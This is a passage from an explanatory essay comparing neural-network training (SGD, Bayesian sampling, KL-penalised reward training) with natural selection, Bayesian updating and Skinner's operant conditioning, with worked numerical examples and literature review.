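Real evolution also violates the assumption that the rule for fitness never changes. Where males are scarce, parents who have sons tend to have more grandchildren, but the advantage disappears as sons become common. The population settles into a mixture instead of continually increasing a fixed measure of fitness. Similarly, when a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, its opponents improve as it does, whereas training on a fixed set of labelled examples has no such feedback.

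The models also don't allow one species to split into two. If a population sat on a mountain pass in the loss, with a valley on each side, some members could go down each side while their average stayed on the pass, where the loss is high. A single network trained by gradient descent would go down only one side. Averages over many runs can mislead in the same way, so the match with gradient descent is most informative while the runs stay close together.

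Where the equivalence holds, gradient descent and mutation with selection take the same path and produce the same network. Whitelam and colleagues point out that the network will then perform equally well on new data whichever procedure trained it. This supports comparing gradient descent with an idealised process of tiny, unbiased mutations, but comparing it with the history of real organisms needs further argument.

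Different mechanisms can produce the same path, but changing the conditions can tell them apart. If the only feedback were whether the model's more probable answer was correct, the slope would be zero almost everywhere and gradient descent on that score would stall, while a breeder could still wait for a mutant that got the answer right. Removing the variation would stop selection but not gradient descent. If all the models in the breeder's population had answered A with probability 0.2, selection would have left the average at 0.2, but a labelled gradient step would still have taken any one of them to 0.55.

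## Selection as Bayesian updating, and training as sampling

The breeder's population of three variants followed the replicator equation, which for separate generations is:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

Statisticians use a rule of the same form, Bayes' rule, to revise the probabilities of rival hypotheses when evidence comes in:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ mean likelihood

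A hypothesis's prior is its probability before the evidence is taken into account, and its posterior is its probability afterward. Its likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose A and B are two types of organism with shares of 0.20 and 0.80, and A leaves twice as many offspring as B. Mean fitness is 0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 1 = 1.2, so A's share rises to 0.40 ÷ 1.2 = 0.33. Now suppose A and B are two hypotheses with prior probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, and the evidence is twice as likely under A. The same arithmetic gives A a posterior probability of 0.33. A second round of either process raises A to 0.50, and a third raises it to 0.67.

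| Natural selection | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|
| share of a type | prior probability of a hypothesis |
| fitness | likelihood |
| mean fitness | overall probability of the evidence |
| share in the next generation | posterior probability |

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed the identity independently. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, recounts that Darwin's cousin Francis Galton had already embodied it in a machine he built for a lecture in 1877. Beads in the top compartment represented the parents' traits, and a shaped divider below removed the beads for offspring that didn't survive. If 20 beads represented trait A and 80 represented trait B, a divider that removed half of the B beads would leave 20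 and 40, so a third of the survivors would have trait A. Statisticians now use Galton's machine to explain Bayes' rule.

Campbell concludes that natural selection is a process of Bayesian inference. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (Czégel and colleagues, 2019) extends this conclusion to selection that acts on groups as well as on their members.

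### What Bayes' rule leaves out

Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as natural selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment". The environment fluctuates because each new piece of evidence brings new likelihoods. There is no variation because Bayes' rule only reweights existing hypotheses, so a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Mutation, by contrast, can introduce a type that was absent. If a population is entirely type B and a tenth of the offspring mutate into type A, A's share goes from 0 to 0.10 in one generation.

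Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, therefore splits each generation into two steps. Selection reweights the types by Bayes' rule, and mutation then moves some of each type's share to other types. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, matches the mutation step to filtering, a different part of Bayesian statistics. For example, a filter tracking an aircraft from noisy radar readings spreads its probabilities over the places the aircraft could have reached since the last reading, then reweights them when the next reading arrives. Pathiraja and Wacker (2025), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, prove a version of this match for continuous time.

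The mathematics is sound, but the interpretation is strained. A filter tracking an aircraft spreads its probabilities because the aircraft may have moved, whereas genes mutate even if the environment stays the same.

Harper also points out that a type's fitness can depend on the rest of the population, as it does for parents of sons when males are scarce, whereas a hypothesis's likelihood doesn't depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. Bayes' rule is therefore a special case of the replicator equation.

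### From a population to a single network

A single network is more like a population in which mutations are very rare. At any time, nearly all its members share a genotype, and the whole population moves from one genotype to another.

In 2005 Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh worked out where such a population spends its time when mutation, selection and chance all act on it. In the form that *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* uses, the result is:

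long-run probability of a genotype ∝ its probability under mutation alone × e^(2N × fitness)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", N is the population size, and fitness is on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 2 depends on the kind of organism. This pattern is a Boltzmann distribution, which in physics gives the probability of each state of a system at a fixed temperature, with low-energy states more probable. High fitness corresponds to low energy, and a large population corresponds to a low temperature, because chance has less effect there.

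Suppose mutation alone would keep the population at A 20% of the time and at B the rest, and A's log fitness is higher by 0.001. With 347 members, selection multiplies the odds of A by e^(2 × 347 × 0.001), or about 2, so the population spends a third of its time at A. With 3,470 members, it spends 99.6% of its time there. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* compares the underlying model to an ideal gas because the model ignores interactions between mutations.

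A posterior over a network's weights has the same form. With the usual negative-log loss, the likelihood of the whole training set is e^(−total loss), so:

posterior probability of the weights ∝ prior probability × e^(−total loss)

Langevin dynamics is a way to draw samples from this posterior. It adds random noise to each gradient step:

new weights = old weights − (ε/2) × gradient + √ε × noise

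Here ε is a small number, the noise is a fresh standard normal number for each weight, and the gradient is taken of the total loss plus a term for the prior. If ε is tiny and the run is very long, the fraction of time the weights spend at each setting matches that setting's posterior probability. Langevin dynamics therefore samples from the Bayesian posterior without comparing variants.

### The noise in SGD

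SGD's noise comes from the choice of batches, so it doesn't automatically have the right size or direction. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, asked when SGD would produce samples from the posterior anyway. They kept the learning rate constant, so that the weights went on wandering around the bottom of a valley in the loss instead of coming to rest. Their analysis makes four assumptions:

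1. The noise in the gradient has a normal distribution.
2. Its size and direction are the same everywhere in the region where the weights wander.
3. The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
4. The loss in that region is a simple bowl that curves upward in every direction.

With a single weight, the wandering matches the posterior when:

learning rate = 2 × batch size ÷ (number of examples × variance of the gradient between examples)

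With batches of 100 from 10,000 examples, the right learning rate for a weight whose gradient has a variance of 1 is 0.02. A second weight whose gradient has a variance of 100 needs a rate of 0.0002, so no single rate suits both. By their formula, the best compromise is about 0.0004, which gives the first weight only 2% of its posterior variance and the second about twice its posterior variance. An exact match needs a matrix of learning rates that evens out the noise in every direction. The size of that matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for a large network. Their examples of a close match come from linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than deep networks.

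Deep networks violate several of these assumptions. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), SGD's noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, tends to follow the curvature of the loss, and often seems to include more very large jumps than normally distributed noise would.

*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that the third assumption can also give qualitatively wrong answers. In one example, there is a single weight and the curvature of the loss varies from batch to batch. If the average curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the continuous approximation predicts that the weight's spread will stabilize as long as the variance of the curvature is below 4. In real SGD, the spread grows without limit once that variance passes 3. The paper also predicts that weights keep drifting apart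 in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and it reports this drift in image and language models. In those directions, SGD has no settled distribution to compare with a posterior.

SGD's noise can also vanish. When a network fits every example perfectly, no batch changes the weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compared SGD to training with Langevin-style noise in a simplified type of network. With clean labels, the measured quantity always ended at the same value under SGD, but at a spread of values under Langevin-style noise.

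Together, these results are strong evidence that a single run of SGD on a deep network doesn't explore the posterior. But many separate runs could still reach each solution roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing networks' outputs instead of their weights. They trained a network with two hidden layers a million times to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Each run started from new random weights and stopped once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded its answers to 100 other images, for which there are about 10³⁰ possible patterns of answers, and counted how often each pattern came up.

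The Bayesian half of the comparison involves no training. In principle, one draws random weights repeatedly, discards every network that gets any training image wrong, and counts how often each pattern of answers occurs among the rest. This would take far too long, so the comparison uses a million samples from an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two methods had 913 patterns in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. Each shared pattern's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. A few tens of patterns made up 90% of each method's results. On average, SGD misclassified 1.88% of the other images and the Bayesian samples misclassified 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for other networks, for variants of SGD such as Adam, and for film reviews and pictures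 of clothing.

This is the best evidence in this area for comparing training with selection, because drawing random networks and keeping those that pass a test is pure blind generate-and-test. Gradient descent need not have favoured the same solutions. The result doesn't depend on noise during training, since the random starting weights could produce the whole spread of solutions. It suggests that the chance of finding a solution depends mostly on how much of the space of possible weights produces it. Mingard and colleagues conclude that this, rather than a special property of SGD, is the main reason networks do well on new data.

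But agreement in outcomes is weak evidence about the mechanism, since SGD found these solutions without drawing and rejecting random networks. The tasks were also small, with two possible answers and at most 100 test images, and agreement within a factor of ten still allows real differences. Mingard and colleagues report smaller effects that depend on the optimiser and its settings.

### Competing regions of weights

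Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the space a solution occupies affects its posterior probability. Suppose a model has two weights, each between −1 and 1, and its loss is the sum of their squares. The weights with a loss below some small limit form a disc, and lowering the limit by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor. If the loss is instead the square of the first weight alone, the second weight has no effect. The low-loss weights then form a strip, and the same change shrinks its area by only a factor of 10. Neural networks have many such directions in which weights can change without affecting the output, so Mandt and colleagues' simple bowl describes them poorly.

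The theory measures this with the learning coefficient, λ. The volume of good weights shrinks roughly as the limit raised to the power λ, so λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. With n training examples, the posterior favours the region of weights with the lowest value of:

n × average loss + λ × ln n

Suppose a simple region has λ = 2 and a complex one has λ = 10, but the complex region's average loss is lower by 0.02. With 1,000 examples, the complex region's better fit raises its log posterior probability by 20 relative to the simple region's, but its extra complexity lowers it by 55, so the simple region is more probable. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 200 and 74, so the complex region is more probable. The switch comes at about 3,200 examples. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes Bayesian learning as selection between such regions,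 which it calls "internal models".

The theory doesn't directly cover SGD, because a single network has to move between regions, while a posterior covers all of them from the start. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, and calls its link to stages in SGD training conjectural. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes supporting evidence that estimates of λ around a network's current weights jump at certain moments in training, as new internal structure forms. Most of this work uses fairly small networks. The jumps fit the theory, but a network following its gradient can also improve suddenly after slowly crossing a plateau.

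Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to close the gap by modelling the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. In their model, SGD settles locally into a version of the posterior that gives more weight to solutions it can easily reach. The correction is plausible, but it assumes that a settled distribution exists. Ignashin and colleagues find none in nearly flat directions, which singular learning theory was built to handle.

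### Reward training with a penalty

In reward training the link with Bayes' rule is exact, at least for the ideal result. Developers often add a penalty to stop the model from moving too far from the original, so that training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × divergence from the original model

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the log of each output's new probability divided by its original one. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model has:

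new probability = original probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, takes two steps. Call the model on the right-hand side the target. Taking logs and rearranging gives:

reward = β × ln(target probability ÷ original probability) + β × ln Z

Putting this into the quantity that training maximises, and cancelling the original probabilities, leaves:

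β × ln Z − β × divergence from the target

The first term is a constant, so the best model is the one with zero divergence from the target, which is the target itself.

If the two-answer model earns a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the optimum depends on β as follows:

| β | e^(1/β) | Best probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 0.9998 |

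The first row repeats the update from 0.20 to 0.33 for organisms and hypotheses. The formula also matches Sella and Hirsh's result. The original model corresponds to mutation alone, and a weak penalty has the same effect as a large population. Without a penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on A.

Korbak and colleagues treat the original model as the prior in Bayes' rule. They update it on an unusual kind of evidence, the supposition that its output is optimal, and the reward sets the likelihood. A badly chosen reward would count as evidence just as much as a good one.

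The formula also describes where training would end if it ran to convergence, and real training may stop well before that. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) note in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a set limit.

### How much a shared equation proves

Iacovacci objects that many processes follow the replicator equation without being Bayesian inference. If a savings account holding £20 doubles while another holding £80 stays the same, the first account's share of the money rises from 0.20 to 0.33, even though nobody has learned anything and the accounts haven't competed.

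The labelled gradient step fits the equation too. It took A from 0.20 to 0.55 and B from 0.80 to 0.45, as if A were about five times as fit as B. The ratio is about 2.4 for the second step on the same example and about 1.6 for the third. So the steps fit the replicator equation with a fitness advantage that shrinks as A becomes more common. If each step counted as equally strong evidence, Bayes' rule would need the same ratio each time. But one can always find such ratios by dividing each new probability by the old one and calling the result a fitness. In the gradient step, the ratios came from a label and a learning rate, and no variant left more offspring than another.

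Frank, whose general law starts from the Price equation, doubted the value of the Bayesian comparison even in biology, writing that it had "never developed into a coherent framework" that contributed significantly to understanding selection. Campbell quotes this remark and replies that Frank's own mathematics is such a framework.

Frank's caution seems right on whether training is selection. The equations show that selection and some kinds of training can both be described as inference, but this doesn't make training a kind of selection. To count as selection, training would need variants whose unequal success causes the change. Such variants are more likely to be found in reward training than in labelled training, because in reward training the model produces different answers and their scores affect which ones become more common.

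## Reinforcement as selection within a lifetime

An animal's actions are obvious candidates for variants. A rat in a new cage sniffs, scratches, rears up and occasionally presses a lever. In 1953 Skinner compared the reinforcement of such actions to natural selection, with new forms of behaviour taking the place of mutations. Skinner (1981) developed the comparison into a general theory in *Selection by Consequences*, arguing that natural selection and operant conditioning are the same kind of cause.

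### Three levels

Skinner's theory has three levels:

| Level | What varies | Which consequences select |
|---|---|---|
| Species | inherited traits | survival and reproduction |
| Individual | actions | reinforcers, such as food |
| Culture | practices, such as ways of growing food | the success of the group |

Natural selection prepares animals only for conditions like those their ancestors met. In Skinner's account, it also produced animals whose behaviour can be reinforced by certain consequences, which lets them adjust to new conditions within a lifetime. Natural selection and reinforcement can produce the same behaviour. Ducklings follow their mother partly because they are born with a tendency to move toward large moving objects, and partly because getting close to such an object reinforces whatever they did to get there. The two processes can also conflict, since unhealthy food can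 still reinforce eating.

Skinner used the theory to explain behavior without appealing to purpose. In his account, a rat presses the lever because earlier presses produced food, not in order to get more, just as a species has eyes because ancestors who saw better left more offspring. He wrote that "only past consequences figure in selection". He also argued that rewards change the person, who then behaves differently, and rejected the idea that people store information about past rewards and look it up when they need it.

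Skinner held that selection by consequences is a kind of cause found only in living things and the machines they make. He added that a computer could model natural selection or operant conditioning if a living thing had programmed it to.

The theory is hard to test when stated this generally. When a species or a habit stays the same for a long time, Skinner says either no new variants appeared or the consequences didn't favour them. One of these explanations will fit any case of stability, so stability alone can't count against the theory. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later accepted the parallel between Darwin and Skinner and used it to argue against both.

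### Shaping

Reinforcement can strengthen only what an animal already does, but a trainer can still produce new behaviour through shaping by successive approximation. A pigeon that never turns in a full circle cannot earn food for doing it, so the trainer first feeds the bird for any turn of more than 60 degrees. Those turns become more common, and because they vary in size, some reach 120 degrees. The trainer then feeds only the larger turns, and keeps raising the standard until the bird goes all the way round.

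Biologists similarly explain complex organs as the result of many small changes, each useful at the time. They have to reconstruct the steps, whereas a trainer can watch them happen. Skinner called operant conditioning "selection in progress" and likened it to a hundred million years of natural selection compressed into a very short time. Shaping also depends on keeping partial successes, which is how Arthur's lottery ticket reached its 23-letter target so quickly.

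But the trainer knows what the final behaviour should be and sets each intermediate standard to lead to it. Shaping in a laboratory is therefore closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. Without a trainer, an animal can acquire a complex behaviour this way only if its surroundings happen to reward the intermediate steps.

### Trial and error inside the head

Dennett defended part of this theory in a 1975 essay, "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away". The law of effect, which Edward Thorndike drew from experiments with cats in puzzle boxes, holds that animals tend to repeat actions that lead to rewards. According to Kerr (2006), in *Behaviourism and the inner environment*, the law is appealing because it explains learning without assuming what it is supposed to explain. Anyone who explains clever behaviour by a clever agent inside the head still has to explain the agent. Natural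 selection avoids this problem in explaining the design of organisms, and the law of effect is meant to avoid it in explaining behaviour.

Skinner's version has trouble explaining how people can do something sensible the first time they meet a problem, when there are no earlier attempts for consequences to select. Dennett responds by moving the trial and error into the mind. One part produces combinations and another chooses among them, so a person can discard bad ideas without acting on them.

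Allowing internal trials preserves the law of effect but gives up Skinner's focus on observable behaviour. It also makes the law harder to refute, because when nobody observes any trials, a defender can say they happened internally. Dennett is right that an explanation of intelligence has to end in processes that need no intelligence. Selection is one such process, but arithmetic is another, so the argument doesn't show that all learning is selection.

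### One definition for genes, antibodies and behaviour

Skinner never set out exact conditions for selection. The philosopher David Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behaviour analyst Sigrid Glenn tried to supply them. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, require three things:

1. Replication: something makes copies that pass on its structure.
2. Variation: the copies sometimes differ.
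3. Environmental interaction: encounters with the surroundings affect which variants get copied.

Replication and interaction also have to alternate, so that changes arising in one round of copying spread or disappear because of what happens next.

Genes fit easily because they replicate and the organisms that carry them interact with the world. The immune system fits too. When an antibody binds to part of a virus, the cell that makes it divides, and some of its descendants make slightly different antibodies. This interaction takes place inside the body, which Hull and colleagues describe as a container for the process, and the changes are lost when the organism dies.

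Operant behaviour also ends with the organism, but most of the interactions are with the outside world. When an animal presses a lever, food arrives and the animal's nervous system changes as a result. It is hard to say what has been copied. Hull and colleagues admit that it is "far from easy" to cover all three cases without making the definition empty, and Hull and Glenn later wrote that operant learning poses more serious problems than the other two.

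Hull and colleagues also argue that all three processes are extremely wasteful, and that this waste is the main reason they can produce novelty. If selection is typically wasteful, a learner that improves with very few failed attempts is unlikely to be learning by selection.

### What would count as a copy?

The psychologists François Tonneau and M. B. C. Sokolowski attacked the comparison in 2000 and 2001, in what Tonneau calls its most detailed critique. Tonneau restates their case in *Reforçamento Operante e Seleção Natural* (2016), whose Portuguese subtitle means "the useless analogy". He starts from Lewontin's conditions, listing reproduction separately, and concludes that operant behaviour only seems to meet them.

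Offspring depend on their parents whether or not any variant has an advantage. Unrewarded responses don't depend on earlier ones in this way, since a rat that didn't press the lever at noon can still press it at one o'clock. Reinforcement does make later presses depend on earlier ones. But if that dependence counts as reproduction, then responses, unlike organisms, reproduce only when there is selection.

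Animals that learn to respond to signals raise another difficulty. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking under a green light but not under a red one. It eventually stops pecking under the red light but starts again as soon as the light turns green. Tonneau compares this to an extinct population that comes back by spontaneous generation when the environment changes.

Defenders of the comparison reply that reinforcement selects a relation between a stimulus and a response, such as pecking when the light is green. Tonneau objects that this relation is only potential while the light is red, and that selection works on things that exist. The objection seems too strong, because even under the red light a trained bird's brain must differ somehow from an untrained bird's. But this answer moves the selection from behaviour to the nervous system, where there is no sign of copying either. As Tonneau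 points out, a network with 10 neurons and 25 connections before reinforcement still has 10 neurons and 25 connections afterward. Reinforcement changes the strength of the connections directly, whereas Darwinian selection changes how many individuals have a trait without changing the trait. The same objection applies to an artificial network whose weights change in place.

It is also unclear what the population is. Tonneau imagines a pigeon that does A, B and C in the order ABCBCACBA. Food follows the last A, and the bird then does A nine more times. The run of ten As could be the result of selection or just a lack of variation. Biologists can tell the two apart because variants live side by side and leave offspring that can be counted. The pigeon produces a single stream of behaviour, so variation and selection have to be judged from the same record.

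The behaviour analyst William Baum offers an answer to both problems. He argues that selection doesn't need copying, only types that recur at different rates because of their effects on the environment. Darwin developed his theory without knowing how genes replicate. In Baum's account, the population is everything an animal does over some period. Its size is limited because a day has only 24 hours, so more time on one activity means less time for others.

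The competition is real because time is limited, and Baum's answer works well for the population. It works less well for copying, because recurrence is a weak requirement. Weather meets it too, and few people would say that weather evolves by selection. A year has a fixed number of days, so more wet days mean fewer dry ones. In some regions rain also makes more rain likely, because water evaporates from the damp soil, so wet days recur partly because of their effects on the environment.

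### Breeding behaviour in a computer

The psychologist J. J. McDowell took a different approach and built a model in which behaviours really do reproduce. In the 2004 version, as Tonneau describes it, each possible response is a number from 0 to 1023, and a range of numbers stands for a kind of action. For example, 0 to 255 might all be lever presses. A response's genotype is its number written as ten binary digits. The model then runs as follows:

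1. The simulated animal makes a response from the current generation.
2. If that response earns a reward, responses with nearby numbers become more likely to be chosen as parents. Otherwise the program picks parents at random.
3. Each new response combines digits from a father and a mother.
4. Mutation changes some of the digits, and the next generation begins.

Suppose the parents are 235 (0011101011 in binary) and 200 (0011001000). A child with the first five digits of 235 and the last five of 200 is 232 (0011101000), which is another lever press. A mutation in the child's last digit would make it 233, while one in the first digit would make it 744, which is some other action. The model therefore produces both small variations on a successful response and occasional large departures from it.

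McDowell tested the model against the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed around 1960. The law states that an animal divides its responses among the options in the same proportions as the rewards it gets from them. If a pigeon has two keys and gets 80% of its food items from the right one, it should make 80% of its pecks there. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* reports that the law describes choices in many species, including humans, but that most studies find undermatching. An undermatching pigeon might make only 70% of its pecks on the right key. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* notes that animals often match even when another pattern would earn them more.

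For a single option, the law takes this form:

response rate = k × reward rate ÷ (reward rate + c)

Here k is the highest response rate the animal can reach, and c reflects the rewards available from doing other things. If k is 100 presses per minute and c is 20 rewards per hour, the law predicts:

| Rewards per hour | Presses per minute |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50 |
| 60 | 75 |
| 180 | 90 |

McDowell's simulated animal closely followed a curve of this shape when rewards became available at random intervals, according to *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*. Under some conditions, its behavior was also consistent with earlier research on rats. In 2007, McDowell and Caron described undermatching as an emergent property of the model, meaning nobody had to build it in.

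This is the best evidence for the selectionist theory, because simple rules of breeding and mutation reproduce measured features of animal behaviour. But the matching law is not evidence for selection in particular. When the law holds, every option yields the same amount of food per response. If the pigeon gets 20 food items for 200 pecks on the left key and 80 for 800 pecks on the right, each key yields one item per ten pecks. If a key yields less per peck the more the bird uses it, as happens when food becomes available at intervals, any learner that gradually shifts its pecks toward the higher-yielding key will settle at matching. It could do this by breeding responses, or by calculating the two rates and adjusting.

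Tonneau calls the model's success indisputable but denies that it supports Skinner. The model's population consists of potential behaviours, most of which the animal never performs, so Tonneau thinks they can only be events in the brain that precede behaviour. McDowell and colleagues seem to accept this, since they wrote in 2008 that evolution had put a copy of itself in the nervous system. This hypothesis about brains needs evidence that something in a brain replicates, which measurements of how often rats press levers can't provide.

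### A law of effect from the Price equation

Matthias Borgstede and colleagues avoid copying altogether by starting from the Price equation, which divides any change in an average into a covariance with fitness and a remainder. Here the average is taken over repeated occasions in one animal's life, such as the trials of an experiment. As Borgstede and Anselme (2024), in *Model-based estimates for operant selection*, explain, these occasions don't have offspring, so the theory replaces fitness with something that predicts it, such as food:

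change in average behaviour = β × covariance of behaviour and food + everything else

The number β is the rate at which the animal's expected evolutionary fitness rises with food. Suppose a pigeon pecks 10, 20 and 30 times in three trials and finds 1, 2 and 3 food items. The covariance between pecks and food is 6.67, so if β is 0.15, selection adds one peck to the average. If the pigeon had found two items in every trial, the covariance would have been zero, and any change in its pecking would have fallen under "everything else".

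Borgstede and Anselme call this equation the covariance-based law of effect. They acknowledge that it is a mathematical identity and makes no testable predictions by itself, and compare it to Newton's second law, which can't predict a particular object's motion until someone specifies the forces. They also concede that the selectionist framework has had little effect on what many behaviour analysts do, possibly because some of them use "operant selection" as another name for reinforcement.

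To make the law useful, Borgstede and Anselme estimate how much of a change in behaviour is due to selection. Suppose a pigeon finds three food items per minute in one trial and five in the next. They calculate how the bird would have behaved in the second trial if it had still found only three, and attribute the difference to selection. If each item takes ten pecks to find, the bird pecked 50 times per minute but would have pecked 30 times, so selection accounts for 20 pecks per minute. They apply the method to pigeons searching for food in the holes of a board, comparing the first and last days of training. They treat the birds' speed, accuracy and choice of where to search as separate targets of selection.

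The estimate is only as accurate as the model used to produce it. A bird that pecked faster on the last day because it was hungrier would also have found more food, and this calculation would count the increase as selection. The law defines "operant selection" exactly, but it can't show that selection caused the change.

### Is the analogy useful?

Tonneau mainly objects that the analogy is trivial. Darwin's comparison between farmers and nature was valuable because it revealed a process that nobody had understood. Skinner's comparison shows that consequences make what they follow more or less frequent, which behaviour analysts had known since the 1930s because it is the definition of operant reinforcement. Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, defend the theory by arguing that "learning" is too vague a term to explain much. They quote Glenn and a colleague,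 who compared using the term to talking about evolution before Darwin had identified how it worked. That criticism of "learning" is fair, but reinforcement was already a more specific explanation before anyone called it selection.

In 1993, José Burgos, John Donahoe and David Palmer published a neural-network model of conditioning based on what they called "selection by reinforcement". This extended Skinner's idea to classical conditioning, which Skinner's version leaves out even though it interacts with operant conditioning. In *Selection by consequences, causality and essentialism*, Burgos (2018) recounts pursuing selection by reinforcement for about a decade before concluding that it had the same flaws as Skinner's version. Burgos still works on the network model, having realised that it "did not need" selection by reinforcement.

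Burgos also rejects Skinner's claim that selection replaces the kind of causation found in classical mechanics. Elliott Sober describes natural selection as a force that changes gene frequencies. The psychologist Peter Killeen explains operant conditioning using Newtonian forces while still treating it as selection. If these accounts are correct, selection is compatible with ordinary mechanical causes, which weakens Skinner's case that it is a special kind of cause.

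The fate of the 1993 model is good evidence that a theory of learning doesn't need the language of selection, but it doesn't show that the language is false. That depends on whether selection requires reproduction. If it does, as Lewontin's conditions and those of Hull and colleagues suggest, the critics have the better case, because nobody has identified what is copied in operant behaviour. If random variation and the retention of successful states are enough, as Arthur proposes, operant conditioning can count as selection.

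If Skinner is right that natural selection and operant conditioning are two cases of one process, then evidence that reward training works like conditioning is also evidence that it is a form of selection. If his critics are right, "Darwinian" and "Skinnerian" are rival descriptions, and reward training could be a clear case of reinforcement without being selection.

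## From the law of effect to reward training of language models

The update rules in reward training grew out of attempts to describe how animals learn. Edward Thorndike stated the earliest, the law of effect, in words and based it largely on the behaviour of cats.

### Cats in boxes

Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) reprinted experiments from 1898 in which he shut hungry cats alone in wooden boxes with food outside. One box opened when the cat pulled a wire loop. Most cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything within reach until they happened to catch the loop. Cat 12's first ten escapes took 160, 30, 90, 60, 15, 28, 20, 30, 22 and 11 seconds, and its 24th took 7. Thorndike concluded that success gradually "stamped in" the movement that worked, while the useless ones died out.

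The movement didn't need a sensible connection to the result. In one box, Thorndike let cats out whenever they licked themselves, and before long they were licking themselves as soon as he put them in. Over time the licks shrank to a quick turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue, and he couldn't explain why.

According to Thorndike's law of effect, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more strongly connected to the situation, so they are more likely to occur when it recurs. Responses closely followed by discomfort become more weakly connected to the situation and less likely to occur. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep.

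He also proposed a law of exercise, by which repetition alone strengthens a connection, but argued that it couldn't by itself explain learning. A cat that claws the bars more often than the loop would get more practice at clawing the bars. In the two-answer model, repetition would likewise favour B, the wrong answer, because the model gives it four times out of five.

### From a law to a formula

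The law of effect doesn't say how much a reward strengthens a response. In the early 1950s Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller supplied a rule in which each event moves the probability of a response a fixed fraction of the way towards a limit:

new probability = old probability + fraction × (limit − old probability)

If each food reward for turning left moves a rat's probability of turning left a tenth of the way toward a limit of 1, a rat that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.55 after one reward and 0.595 after two. In *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, Bush and Mosteller (1953) applied their model to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, and people learning words or choosing between two options.

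In 1973 the economist John Cross made the size of the step depend on the size of the reward. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, give the rule for rewards between 0 and 1:

action taken: new probability = p + reward × (1 − p)

every other action: new probability = p − reward × p

Here p is the action's old probability. One can slow the learning by multiplying both changes by a small step size. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the two-answer model goes from 0.20 to 0.28 when it draws A and stays at 0.20 when it draws B. It draws A one time in five, so A's probability rises by an average of 0.016 per trial. For any number of actions, the average is:

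average change = step size × p × (action's expected reward − average reward)

This is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learner's path converges to the replicator equation as the steps shrink and time becomes continuous. They offered this as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread in a population. Ianni found that learning models with faster early progress also follow equations of this type, up to an error term.

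The match holds only under the conditions that Börgers and Sarin set out, and large steps can break it. Suppose B earns 0.5 instead of 0 and the step size is 1. Each time the model draws B, A's probability halves, from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0.05, and the model has a 65% chance of never drawing A at all. The replicator equation, however, predicts that A, the better answer, always takes over. Smaller steps make this failure less likely, much as a larger population is less likely to lose a useful gene by chance.

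### Reward inside a network

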